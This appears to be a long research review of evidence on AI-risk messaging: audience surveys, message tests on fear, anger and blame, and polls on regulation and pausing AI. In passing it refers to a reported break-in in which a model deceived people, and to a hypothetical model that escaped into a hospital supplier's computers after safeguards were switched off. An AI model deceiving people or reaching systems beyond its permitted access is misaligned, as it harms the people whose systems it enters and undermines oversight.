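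Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but they chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few changed answers could move the median by a whole range. 61% didn't change their estimate.

People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more:

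| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Without a control group, nobody can know how much of the rise the talk caused. People who have just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone may feel they should give a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, perhaps because some were unimpressed and left. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been about four percentage points instead of six. One of the two researchers also gave the talk they were studying.

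The audience was also unusual in that 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the talk could barely increase overall agreement. But the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone wanted a pause or planned to do anything.

They told survey respondents to assume that AI companies would continue largely without outside intervention. This instruction is worth copying because without it, someone who found the talk alarming but expected governments to respond might have given a low estimate.

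Other before-and-after studies have the same weakness. In Wilson's pilot study, people read a three-minute article on superintelligence. Afterward, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. In an earlier set of ten small surveys, 500 Americans and Dutch people read or watched media items about existential risk, and awareness rose in 40% of them on average. Counting only the people whose answers went up is misleading, because some answers would go up by chance even if the article or video had no effect.

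The larger rise among newcomers is easier to believe than the overall rise, because social pressure alone would probably not affect newcomers so much more than experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers some support for this difference. In its survey, AI experts read articles about AI safety. They liked some of the articles, especially an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but became only slightly more concerned, and the change could easily have been due to chance.

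### When extinction competes with other messages

People in these experiments usually read about one kind of risk, but in real life, warnings about extinction compete with warnings about jobs, children and many other things. Trippenbach and colleagues tested that competition with a ranking exercise in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The survey asked which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

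Existential risk ranked last of the six themes. It was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, and its best rank was fourth, among 18- to 24-year-olds. Jobs ranked first and children second, and the messages about children were the most consistent.

A computer randomly chose which messages appeared in each question, but there was no control group, so a message can rank last and still persuade people.

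Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which suggests that warnings of mass death don't always do poorly. People may be receptive to warnings about disasters if they can picture them.

With only three messages per theme, a single weak one can also make the whole theme look less effective. This happened with mental health, where one message had someone say that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Different messages about extinction might have done better, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than how it was written.

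The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which are advocacy or communications organisations. They recommend starting with everyday harms and using the resulting pressure to win broader safety laws, and their results support this strategy. But they also want action on catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to fail.

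The survey took place in October 2025, about nine months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The low ranking may partly reflect how hypothetical the danger seemed then. The 2026 focus groups suggest that messages about losing control of AI might now rank higher, but confirming this would require repeating the survey.

The wording of the question also matters. In the poll reported in Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, extinction was one of the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI. The two results are compatible, because someone may think extinction is a strong reason not to build a technology and still be more likely to sign a petition about their child's chatbot than one about extinction.

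### Why concern may not lead to action

Most people who read a catastrophe message are still unlikely to act on it. In the Oxford experiment, the fear article raised the share of people who saw the risk as extremely high by seven percentage points. If one in ten of those additional people then wrote to a representative, the article would have increased the share of readers who write by 0.7 percentage points, which a survey of a few hundred people would almost certainly not detect.

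Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines why people reject the view that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, which 36% mentioned, was that other problems, particularly climate change, were more important. A message that makes AI seem more dangerous won't win over these people unless it also makes AI seem more urgent than the problems they already worry about.

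Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages performed poorly. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for all three comes from studies of other topics.

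The first explanation, that people reject messages about death, fits the experiments on AI least well. If it were right, the fear article should not have raised risk ratings, and the existential-risk headlines should not have made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. People might accept the message while reading it and avoid the subject afterwards, but testing that would require asking them again weeks later.

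The third explanation fits better because it would account for the popularity of messages about jobs and children, the small advantage of stories about individuals, and the strong reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. But personal relevance isn't enough to make people act either. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

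A low sense of efficacy could also hold people back. In the Oxford experiment, a stronger sense of efficacy was associated with more support for a regulator, and it probably matters even more for actions that take more effort than answering a survey.

Catastrophe messages may also add little support for some policies. If the people in Engagious's focus groups were typical, much of the public would accept safety tests and incident reports without believing that AI could end the world. A message about extinction could then make people much more worried but barely change their support for regulation. A pause is more drastic, and support for it depends more on how serious people think the danger is, which may be why the fear article raised support for a pause the most.

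However, a campaign can succeed even if few people act. If a catastrophe message reached ten million Americans and had the effect in the example above, it would produce 70,000 more letters. That increase would be too small to show up in a typical national poll, but members of Congress would notice the letters.

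## Experiments and message tests on anger and blame about AI

In a large British trial, anger was more closely associated with willingness to act on AI's harms than fear was. The researchers randomly assigned what people read but not what they felt, so the trial can't show that anger caused that willingness. Campaigners' and pollsters' tests of blame have a similar weakness, because the messages that name a culprit also differ from the alternatives in their subject, facts and proposed remedies.

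### Eleven harms and a petition

Social Change Lab ran a trial in 2026 to find out which of AI's harms move people from concern to action. It tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults. The arguments covered subjects such as environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction caused by superintelligent AI. In an article carried by ZNetwork, the group reports that environmental harm came first and extinction last. Job losses, which people most often bring up unprompted, came well below environmental harm.

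*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology entrepreneur, gives four scores from the trial's index of willingness to act:

| Argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The environmental argument scored seven times as high as the one about extinction, but that would mean it was seven times as effective only if a score of zero meant no effect. Neither the article nor the post explains how the group calculated the index. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the group rescaled the results to set the best argument's score to 100. It may also have combined several outcomes. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the group planned to measure both what people intended to do and what they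 did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

Suppose the index averages three outcomes, and on each the best argument gets 100 and the worst gets 0. If 29% of people sign a petition after reading about the environment, 26% sign after reading about extinction, and the other arguments fall in between, the environment argument scores 100 on that outcome and the extinction argument scores 0, though they differ by only three percentage points. An argument that scored 0 on two outcomes and 42 on the third would average 14. The published scores could therefore reflect either large or small differences in the arguments' effects.

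According to the post, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. This figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which argument produced the signatures. Chance would also have a lot of influence on a ranking by signatures alone. If each person read one argument and the groups were equal, about 315 people read each one. With 27% signing, the standard error for a single group is

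√(0.27 × 0.73 / 315) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

Even if all 11 arguments worked equally well, chance alone would typically put the highest-scoring one about 3.2 standard errors, or about eight percentage points, above the lowest.

An index based on several outcomes would be less noisy. Extinction also came last in the American ranking exercise by Trippenbach and colleagues, so its low position is probably not due to chance. The order in the middle is less certain. Jobs came first in the American exercise, but that list had no environmental theme to rank against them. The British trial didn't cover children's use of AI companions, and children ranked second in the American exercise.

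### Who was angry, and about what

People may have brought their anger with them to the trial. Suppose that 40% of participants already distrust technology companies, and that anger has no effect on anyone's decision to sign:

| | Share of participants | Share who feel angry | Share who sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust technology companies | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 20% | 15% |

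Two-thirds of the angry people in this example are distrustful, compared with a quarter of the others. As a result, 35% of angry people sign the petition and about 23% of the others do. A researcher would find a clear link between anger and signing, even though calming everyone down wouldn't reduce the number of signatures.

Some of the anger in the real trial probably came from the news. The post's author reports that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the peak week of a scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people had used to make intimate deepfakes. Someone furious about Grok might have signed the petition whichever argument they read.

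The two accounts of the trial also describe the result differently. Social Change Lab calls anger the emotion "most strongly associated with action", while the post's author calls it the only one that predicted action. Both could be true, because frightened people are often angry too. Fear may have been linked with action on its own, but not after the researchers accounted for anger. In that case, frightened people could still be more likely to act than calm ones.

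The post's author says three things moved people to act: anger, harm that was already happening, and harm to people they felt responsible for. A data centre that drains a town's water involves the last two and is likely to cause anger too, while extinction is a future event. The trial therefore can't easily separate the effect of anger from that of a present danger.

It may also matter whether people think they can do something about a harm. In the ZNetwork article, Social Change Lab points out that every data centre needs a planning application, a zoning decision, a water permit and officials willing to approve it. Residents can try to block a data centre at each of these points. If people act on environmental harm because they can see how to stop it, a campaign that makes them angrier about extinction might not get them to act unless it also gives them a comparable way to do so.

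Social Change Lab had favoured anger before it ran the trial. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), one of its writers had called anger the "most obvious ingredient" of a successful movement. The group also receives money from the Climate Emergency Fund, which has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. However, the group registered the trial's plan in advance, which limited its freedom to pick results that suited it or its funder. Its funding proposal also promised evidence for AI safety campaigners, who had little reason to hope that the extinction message would come last.

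The trial compared different harms, not different ways of describing the same harm, so it didn't test blame messages. For example, an argument about water use can accuse a company of draining a reservoir or just give the number of litres used. A petition for regulation also doesn't show whether angry people would prefer a pause or a fine.

### Speeches about AI and jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, randomised political messages about a single subject, the effect of AI and automation on the economy. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. A control group of 3,304 read no message. The others read one of three invented political statements, each three paragraphs long:

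- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised both.

The pessimistic statement is the closest to a blame message, because workers suffer in it and a politician promises to defend them. But its central claim is an economic forecast, which can be made without blaming anyone. The main outcomes were beliefs, policy preferences and petitions, so the results don't show whether the statement made readers angry, afraid or neither.

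In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table gives the change after each statement, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Pessimistic | Balanced | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | +6.7 | +4.0 | −2.6 |
| Mentions job losses when explaining why | +12.1 | +5.5 | −2.9 |

The 6.7-point rise is about 0.14 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the PG&E video's effect on the average climate policy question in the wildfire experiment by Algan and colleagues. A gloomy speech about AI can increase demand for government action.

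It had much less influence on what people wanted the government to do. Participants chose from nine policies, which the researchers sorted into five groups. All three statements, including the optimistic one, increased support for education and redistribution by similar amounts. They also slightly increased support for regulating big technology companies more strongly or breaking them up, though this result was only borderline significant. Simply thinking about AI may make people want these policies more, whatever they have just read about it.

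The clearest exception was a tax on robots, which readers of the pessimistic statement supported more than readers of the optimistic one did. The optimistic and balanced statements also each raised support for innovation tax credits by more than three points. Breaking up a company is the most punitive item on the list, but the researchers combined it with regulation, so the results can't show whether pessimism increased demand for punishment in particular.

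#### From wanting a policy to signing for it

Participants could also choose one of three petitions matching the three statements. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by about three percentage points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that political messages about AI change policy preferences in the expected direction but reduce mobilisation overall. A large increase in willingness after the pessimistic statement is therefore unlikely. A message may increase support for government action without making people more willing to act themselves.

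Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3% followed the link at the end of the survey and signed on Change.org. With so few signatures, the experiment could detect only large differences between the groups. The margin of error when comparing one statement with the control group is about 0.9 percentage points, so a statement could have raised signing from 3% to 3.8%, an increase of more than a quarter, without producing a significant result.

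People who wanted to promote AI seem to have been the least committed. In the control group, more than a quarter of those willing to sign a petition chose the optimistic one. Across the whole sample, it received only 12% of the signatures, compared with 52% for the balanced petition and 36% for the pessimistic one.

Social Change Lab's much higher signing rate, more than a quarter, is not evidence that its arguments were more persuasive. Many people will tick a box but won't open a new page, so the number of steps can matter more than the message. The two surveys were also run in different countries, more than a year apart, with petitions that asked for different things.

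Angry language may help a petition spread without adding many signatures. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study of 24,785 Change.org petitions and the X posts that shared them. Posts that expressed outrage helped petitions spread but didn't always bring more signatures. The study did not randomise which posts expressed outrage, and the petitions covered many subjects.

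#### Did the speeches divide people?

Affective intelligence theory predicts that anger makes people rely more on what they already believe, but Battiston and colleagues found the opposite. The pessimistic and optimistic statements each had more effect on people who had held the opposing view of the technology, so opinions moved closer together.

The theory may still be right, because the statements may not have made many people angry. People who already expected mass unemployment and wanted the government to intervene also couldn't move much further in that direction. In 2024 many people knew little about AI. Only 24% knew that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction, and people who haven't yet formed a firm opinion are easier to influence. Opinions about AI may have become firmer since then.

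### Messages people like and messages that persuade them

Campaigns often use dial tests to find out which parts of a message people like. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* combines a survey of 2,774 British adults, focus groups, and dial tests in which people scored five policy messages from 0 to 100. The messages that did best named an actor, a consequence and a remedy.

For the story about Larkfield, such a message might run:

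> Larkfield's managers switched off two safeguards. Their model got into a hospital supplier's computers. The law should require an independent test before any company releases a model like this.

This is a blame message with a precautionary request. People might like it because it blames somebody, because it is concrete, or because they already support independent tests. Comparing five messages can't separate these explanations. To estimate the effect of each element and of every combination, researchers would need eight versions of the same message, one for each way of including or omitting the actor, the consequence and the remedy.

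A high score also doesn't mean that a message changed anyone's mind. In Diffusion's survey, 69% of adults were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited. A worried audience will tend to turn the dial up for a speaker who shares its worries. Suppose two messages produce these results:

| | Average dial score | Support for safety tests without the message | Support with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
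| Message A | 75 | 80% | 80% |
| Message B | 55 | 80% | 85% |

A campaign that relied on the dial tests would choose message A, which persuades nobody. Message B might irritate some listeners but give others a reason they hadn't considered. The campaign would need a randomised experiment to find the better message. Diffusion also ran randomised A/B tests on people's policy priorities, but its finding about actors, consequences and remedies comes from the dial tests.

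People can even prefer the less effective message. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with the protest group Extinction Rebellion that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. Some adverts for local climate events used a polite invitation and others an urgent instruction. People said they preferred the polite wording, but the urgent wording worked better, which shows why a campaign should measure what people do as well as what they like. The result doesn't show that accusing AI labs would work, because the adverts were about climate and urgency is not the same as anger.

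#### Putting people back into the story

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) offers a different reason to name an actor. It advises communicators to emphasise the people who design, operate and apply AI, because this helps the public see that people can influence the technology. It also recommends real examples of harm to communities, particularly marginalised ones, so that people see AI as a matter of justice that calls for changes in policy.

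The FrameWorks Institute developed its advice with 8,255 people in the United States between December 2022 and August 2024, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). It used short interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with a nationally representative sample.

The advice relies on human control, and seeing people as in control is also one of the appraisals associated with anger. A message saying that a manager decided to switch off a safeguard gives readers someone to blame, but it also shows them that a person could have left it on. A blame message may therefore raise efficacy, the belief that rules can make a difference, even among people who stay calm. A message that presents AI as arriving without any human decision neither gives readers someone to blame nor shows them that people have control. Researchers who find that a blame message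 works should check whether it raised efficacy before they attribute the effect to anger.

#### The same anger, different choices

Angry people may not want the same thing. Diffusion studied people who had voted Labour in 2024 and were now leaving the party, and found that those most worried about AI were the most likely to leave. It describes the same anger among voters who moved in opposite directions. Some had given up on the political system, wanted a "hard reset" and were moving to the right-wing party Reform. Others still believed that somebody could fix the system and were moving to the left-wing Greens.

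AI was only one of many reasons to leave Labour, and the survey can't show that trust caused the split. But experiments could test whether trust in government affects which AI policies angry people prefer. An angry reader who trusts the government might want it to inspect Larkfield, while an equally angry reader who distrusts it might expect the inspectors to be useless and prefer to stop the company from building models.

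### A real incident in a campaign script

Engagious used focus groups to develop a complete campaign script, which it tested separately on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. July's warnings from the leaders of AI companies failed with conservatives. The August script's account of the Hugging Face break-in may have succeeded with them because it didn't require them to trust those leaders.

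The August script began with present problems, such as job losses, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then described the break-in, including the model's deception, and went on to future dangers, from people using AI to control others to AI itself threatening humanity. It ended with regulations that it presented as necessary because the leading companies weren't taking safety seriously. The script therefore combined a catastrophe message, a blame message and proposed remedies.

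Engagious had expected to need the first part because it thought a speaker who began with people's everyday worries would gain enough credibility to raise catastrophic ones. It hadn't foreseen that the script would also need a real incident. Since participants heard about everyday problems first, the tests don't show whether the break-in would have been as persuasive on its own.

They also don't show how persuasive the script would be after a strong rebuttal. Participants also heard an opposing script, which promised great advances in health, longevity and food production, and an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Participants didn't believe many of these claims, and Engagious considered the arguments weak. Real opponents might instead argue that regulation would let China take the lead, which already worried some of the conservative men.

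The tests had no control group, and Engagious doesn't give the number of participants. Focus groups are usually small. If each of the four audiences had one group of ten in each round, 40 people would have heard each script. A comparison between rounds would then have a margin of error of about 0.44 standard deviations, so only a very large change would stand out from chance. Participants in a focus group also hear one another, so one horrified person can influence the others.

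These tests are still useful for finding out what people don't understand or believe. An experiment with thousands of participants might have shown that the July script did badly among conservatives, but not that they thought its dangers sounded like scaremongering. The next step would be to randomly assign half of a large sample to the July script and half to the August script in the same week, with the break-in as the only difference between the scripts.

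### The same facts with fear and with blame

None of these studies gives people the same facts about AI and varies only whether the text stresses the danger or who is to blame. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* has a similar design, presenting the same kinds of harm through either one victim or statistics, but both versions were about the harm rather than who was to blame. So it is unclear how much of a blame message's effect comes from the accusation and how much from the news that somebody behaved badly. It is also unclear whether blaming one AI lab makes people trust the others less or reassures them that the others are more careful.

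Researchers could test this directly by giving every reader all the facts from both Larkfield texts. One version would put the uncontainable model in the headline and the final sentence, and the other would put the managers there. Every reader would then answer one question about fining Larkfield and another about an industry-wide pause.

Asking the same people both questions would make the experiment much cheaper. Suppose the version about the managers raises support for a fine by 0.1 standard deviations more than the other version, and the version about the model raises support for a pause by 0.1 more. As in the Oxford example, researchers would need about 1,570 people per group to detect either difference on its own. But they could also subtract each person's support for a pause from their support for a fine. The two versions would differ by 0.2 on this new score. If the correlation between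 the two answers is 0.5, the score has a standard deviation of 1, so the number of people needed in each group is

2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² ≈ 390

The researchers could then find out with fewer than 800 people whether blame changes which policy readers prefer, though they couldn't reliably measure its effect on either policy separately.

The result could still be due more to attention than to anger. Even calm readers might favour a fine because they had just read a sentence about the managers and still had them in mind.

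## Polls, campaigns and elections

Surveys can show whether people who see more risk in AI, or who trust AI labs less, also want stricter policies. If catastrophe messages work mainly by raising risk estimates and blame messages mainly by lowering trust, these relationships give a rough idea of how much each could change policy preferences. Perceived risk predicts support for regulation better than distrust does. But when people choose between policies, the alternative on offer can affect their choice far more than a typical message does.

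### Perceived risk, trust and support for regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity agreed more strongly, as did people who knew more about AI. Political ideology, trust in technology firms and trust in government had no significant link with the answer.

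An earlier American survey gave a somewhat different result. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed 1,099 adults' mid-2023 answers about slowing AI development and banning some kinds of AI, such as AI smarter than humans. The table shows how much support changes, in standard deviations, when each attitude is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same.

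| Attitude | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor in this study too, but people who trusted AI companies were less keen to slow development. The two studies may disagree because they asked about different policies. Someone who trusts OpenAI can agree that AI requires regulation, which OpenAI has requested, and still oppose a law that slows the company down. In the seven-country study, people with more trust in technology firms had a weaker preference for governments, rather than firms, to write the rules. Distrust of labs may therefore affect how strict people want the rules to be, and who they want to write them, more than whether they want rules at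 all.

Trust may still be related to general support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned their analysis of this relationship in advance, and about 39% of their respondents failed a demanding attention check. Careless answers make weak relationships harder to detect.

Trust could also affect policy preferences through perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues' figures for trust in companies were −0.27 for slowing AI and −0.11 for bans before they accounted for perceived risk. Accounting for it roughly halved the first and removed the second. People who distrust the companies may find AI riskier and so want to slow it down, in which case a blame message could build support for a slowdown by making AI seem more dangerous. But people who already find AI dangerous may come to distrust whoever builds it, and a single survey can't show which came first.

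Two of the three questions behind the positive figures for trust in government asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is closer to efficacy than to trust. On the third question, which asked how much people trusted governments, people with more trust were less supportive of a slowdown (r = −0.28), perhaps because they tended to trust companies as well. The positive figures therefore fit Witte's model better than they fit the idea that trust in government makes people want regulation.

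Even if the link between perceived risk and support for slowing AI were entirely causal, a catastrophe message that raised perceived risk by 0.25 standard deviations would raise support by only 0.25 × 0.49, or about 0.12. The real effect is probably smaller, because some people dislike new technology in general and would score high on both measures whatever they had read.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which respondents chose between pairs of regulatory proposals. Changing a proposal's aim from promoting innovation to protecting people's safety made respondents about 12 percentage points more likely to choose it. That was roughly four times the effect of having governments rather than firms write the rules, or of making the rules international. The preference for safety was stronger among people who considered AI's consequences unpredictable. This fits the appraisal-tendency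 framework, which associates fear with uncertainty, although the survey didn't measure fear.

### Support for regulation and for a pause

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough. Rutgers University asked people to choose between strict and minimal regulation (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026), and the AI Policy Institute asked them to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI development (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), which is related to policy preferences but doesn't measure them directly.

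| Sponsor and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Is the government "doing enough to regulate the use of AI"? | 74% no, 13% yes |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
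| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

The AI Policy Institute recruited 1,007 likely voters from panels that anyone can join, while AP-NORC drew 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits at random. Random recruitment makes the AP-NORC figures more reliable, but the institute's poll is more useful for studying wording because the institute asked about the same proposals in several different questions.

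One of those proposals was to ban AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. This amounts to a pause with no fixed end date.

| Question | For the halt | Against |
|---|---|---|
| This ban, or no regulation? | 63% | 17% |
| This ban, or mandatory standards? | 21% | 66% |
| Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? (agree or disagree) | 82% | 8% |

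Support for the ban was 42 percentage points lower when the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no regulation. Few messages could have an effect that large. A message that raised support by 0.2 standard deviations would move it from 21% to about 27%. A campaign for a pause might therefore gain more by persuading people that standards won't work than by making them more afraid or angry. The facts in the catastrophe message about Larkfield already give people reason to doubt standards, while those in the blame message make standards look sufficient.

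The 82% figure is harder to interpret because the statement doesn't mention a law or any downside. Someone who expects companies to demonstrate control next year can agree with it without wanting any delay. People also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. In the 2023 survey, average agreement with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" was 4.90 out of 7. Average agreement with the opposite statement was 3.40, which corresponds to support of 4.60 when the scale is reversed.

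Some people who support a pause in AI development also support regulated development. In a survey the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in October 2025, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, more than a third of the sample must have supported both. Many people may see either answer as a way to ask for caution. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a September poll that similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

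These questions all leave out whether other countries would have to stop too. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of registered voters wanted the US to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently, so a pause that depends on a treaty might have less support than one that simply lasts "until safety is proven".

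### Where support is already high

If 90% of people already support a policy, a message can win over at most the other 10%. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, and it can make a persuasive message look useless.

In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany with a Bayesian network, a model that shows which answers help to predict others. Ninety percent of respondents said there should be legal requirements for AI. Fear that AI would become uncontrollable was almost unrelated to that answer, but it was clearly related to whether people thought the EU's proposed AI rules were strict enough.

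| I fear AI will become uncontrollable | EU rules not strict enough | There should be legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 48% | about 91% |
| Strongly disagree | 17% | about 88% |

The figures in the last column are estimates based on the probabilities that Cremaschi and colleagues published. Answers to the question about strictness show that frightened people want stricter regulation. A survey with only the yes-or-no question would suggest that fear is unrelated to support for regulation.

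Cremaschi and colleagues also report that fear explains 87.7% of the variance in views on the EU's rules. Their own probabilities imply that fear accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether people think the rules are too weak, so the 87.7% can't be a share of all the variation in views. It is probably a share of what the model as a whole can explain. Fear is a useful predictor of what people think of the rules, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

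When support is already high, experiments also need more participants. Suppose a message makes everyone slightly more favourable to a policy, by 0.2 standard deviations of their underlying attitude. If half of people supported the policy before, support rises to 58%, and an experiment needs about 620 people per group to detect the change reliably. If 90% supported it before, support rises to only 93%, and the experiment needs about 1,270 per group. With 500 people per group, researchers could easily conclude that the message had failed.

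A message can change how much a policy matters to people without changing how many support it. In a hypothetical district, 80% of voters support safety testing both before and after an advertising campaign, but the share who would switch candidates over that issue rises from 2% to 4%. A poll about support would show no change, even though the campaign had doubled the number of votes that depend on the issue.

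Asking people how important a policy is doesn't always solve the problem, because they can call every policy important without giving anything up. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half said this of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China. An experimenter could therefore make respondents choose between safety and one of those goals.

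### Distrust of motives and doubts about competence

Many Americans distrust the motives of AI companies. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether AI companies and developers were encouraging the use of AI for each of four reasons:

| Reason | Yes |
|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% |
| Replace human workers | 78% |
| Make scientific and medical advances | 71% |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% |

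Among respondents, 78% believed that companies want power and 71% believed that they want scientific advances, so at least 49% must have believed both. Majorities in both parties held the belief about power, including 83% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans. A message blaming greedy or power-hungry companies would therefore repeat what many people already believe. It might still anger them, but it would have limited room to lower their trust.

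The 2023 survey measured trust in AI companies' motives separately from trust in their competence. Respondents said whether they trusted the makers of large language models to "put safety over profits", and whether they trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. "No" counted as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. The average for motives was 3.19. The published average for control is 4.84, but this is probably a misprint, because it matches another row exactly and the average of the whole trust index implies a figure of about 3.4. If so, Americans in 2023 had about equally little trust in the companies' motives and in their competence. Bullock and colleagues combined the two questions into one index, so their results can't show which kind of distrust goes with wanting a slowdown.

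People who doubt only a lab's motives might be satisfied with inspections and fines, but those who doubt its competence have more reason to want a pause, because inspectors can't enforce safeguards that haven't been invented.

People who distrust companies don't necessarily trust the government. In the May CBS poll, about two-thirds of adults doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. The Future of Life Institute's respondents ranked technology companies fourth among the bodies that should decide how AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But in a December 2025 poll by Fox News, voters were divided over whether Congress should take control of AI development or the industry should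 monitor itself. The mention of Congress may have put off people who would accept a regulator.

Rutgers University found that 30% of Americans described themselves as angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024, while half said they were worried. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had become less positive after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. These figures don't show whom people are angry with. A laid-off designer might blame an employer, a parent might blame a chatbot company, and someone who thinks the danger is hype might blame journalists.

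#### When labs issue the warning

Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of companies developing the most capable models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Someone who hears Larkfield's chief executive ask for a slowdown may have more trust in the company's motives, since a slowdown would cost it money, but less trust in its ability to control what it builds. A more cynical listener may ask why Larkfield doesn't just stop, and conclude that the warning is hypocritical or a form of advertising.

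Little direct evidence shows which reaction is more common. In Engagious's July focus groups, warnings from lab leaders persuaded liberals to some extent but not conservatives. This result doesn't show whether the warnings changed anyone's trust in the labs. A single question about trust could miss such a change, because if people trusted the labs' motives more but their competence less, the two changes could cancel out. An experiment could attribute the same warning to either a lab leader or an independent scientist, then ask about motives and competence separately.

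### Data centres and human extinction

Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major political races by October 2026. Campaigns against them can name a company and a local cost, which makes it easy to assign blame, while protests about extinction concern a future event with no single culprit. Support for data-centre campaigns does not show that anger motivates people better than fear, because the two kinds of campaign differ in many other ways. The table compares a protest about extinction with a hypothetical application by Larkfield to build a data centre outside a town.

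| | Larkfield's data centre | Protest about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | One company | Several labs and governments |
| Who bears the cost | Residents, through water use, noise or electricity bills | Everyone, wherever they live |
| When the harm occurs | During construction and use | At an unknown date, if at all |
| Decision to contest | A vote on a planning application | Usually no single decision |
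| Who decides | Local officials | National governments, including foreign ones |
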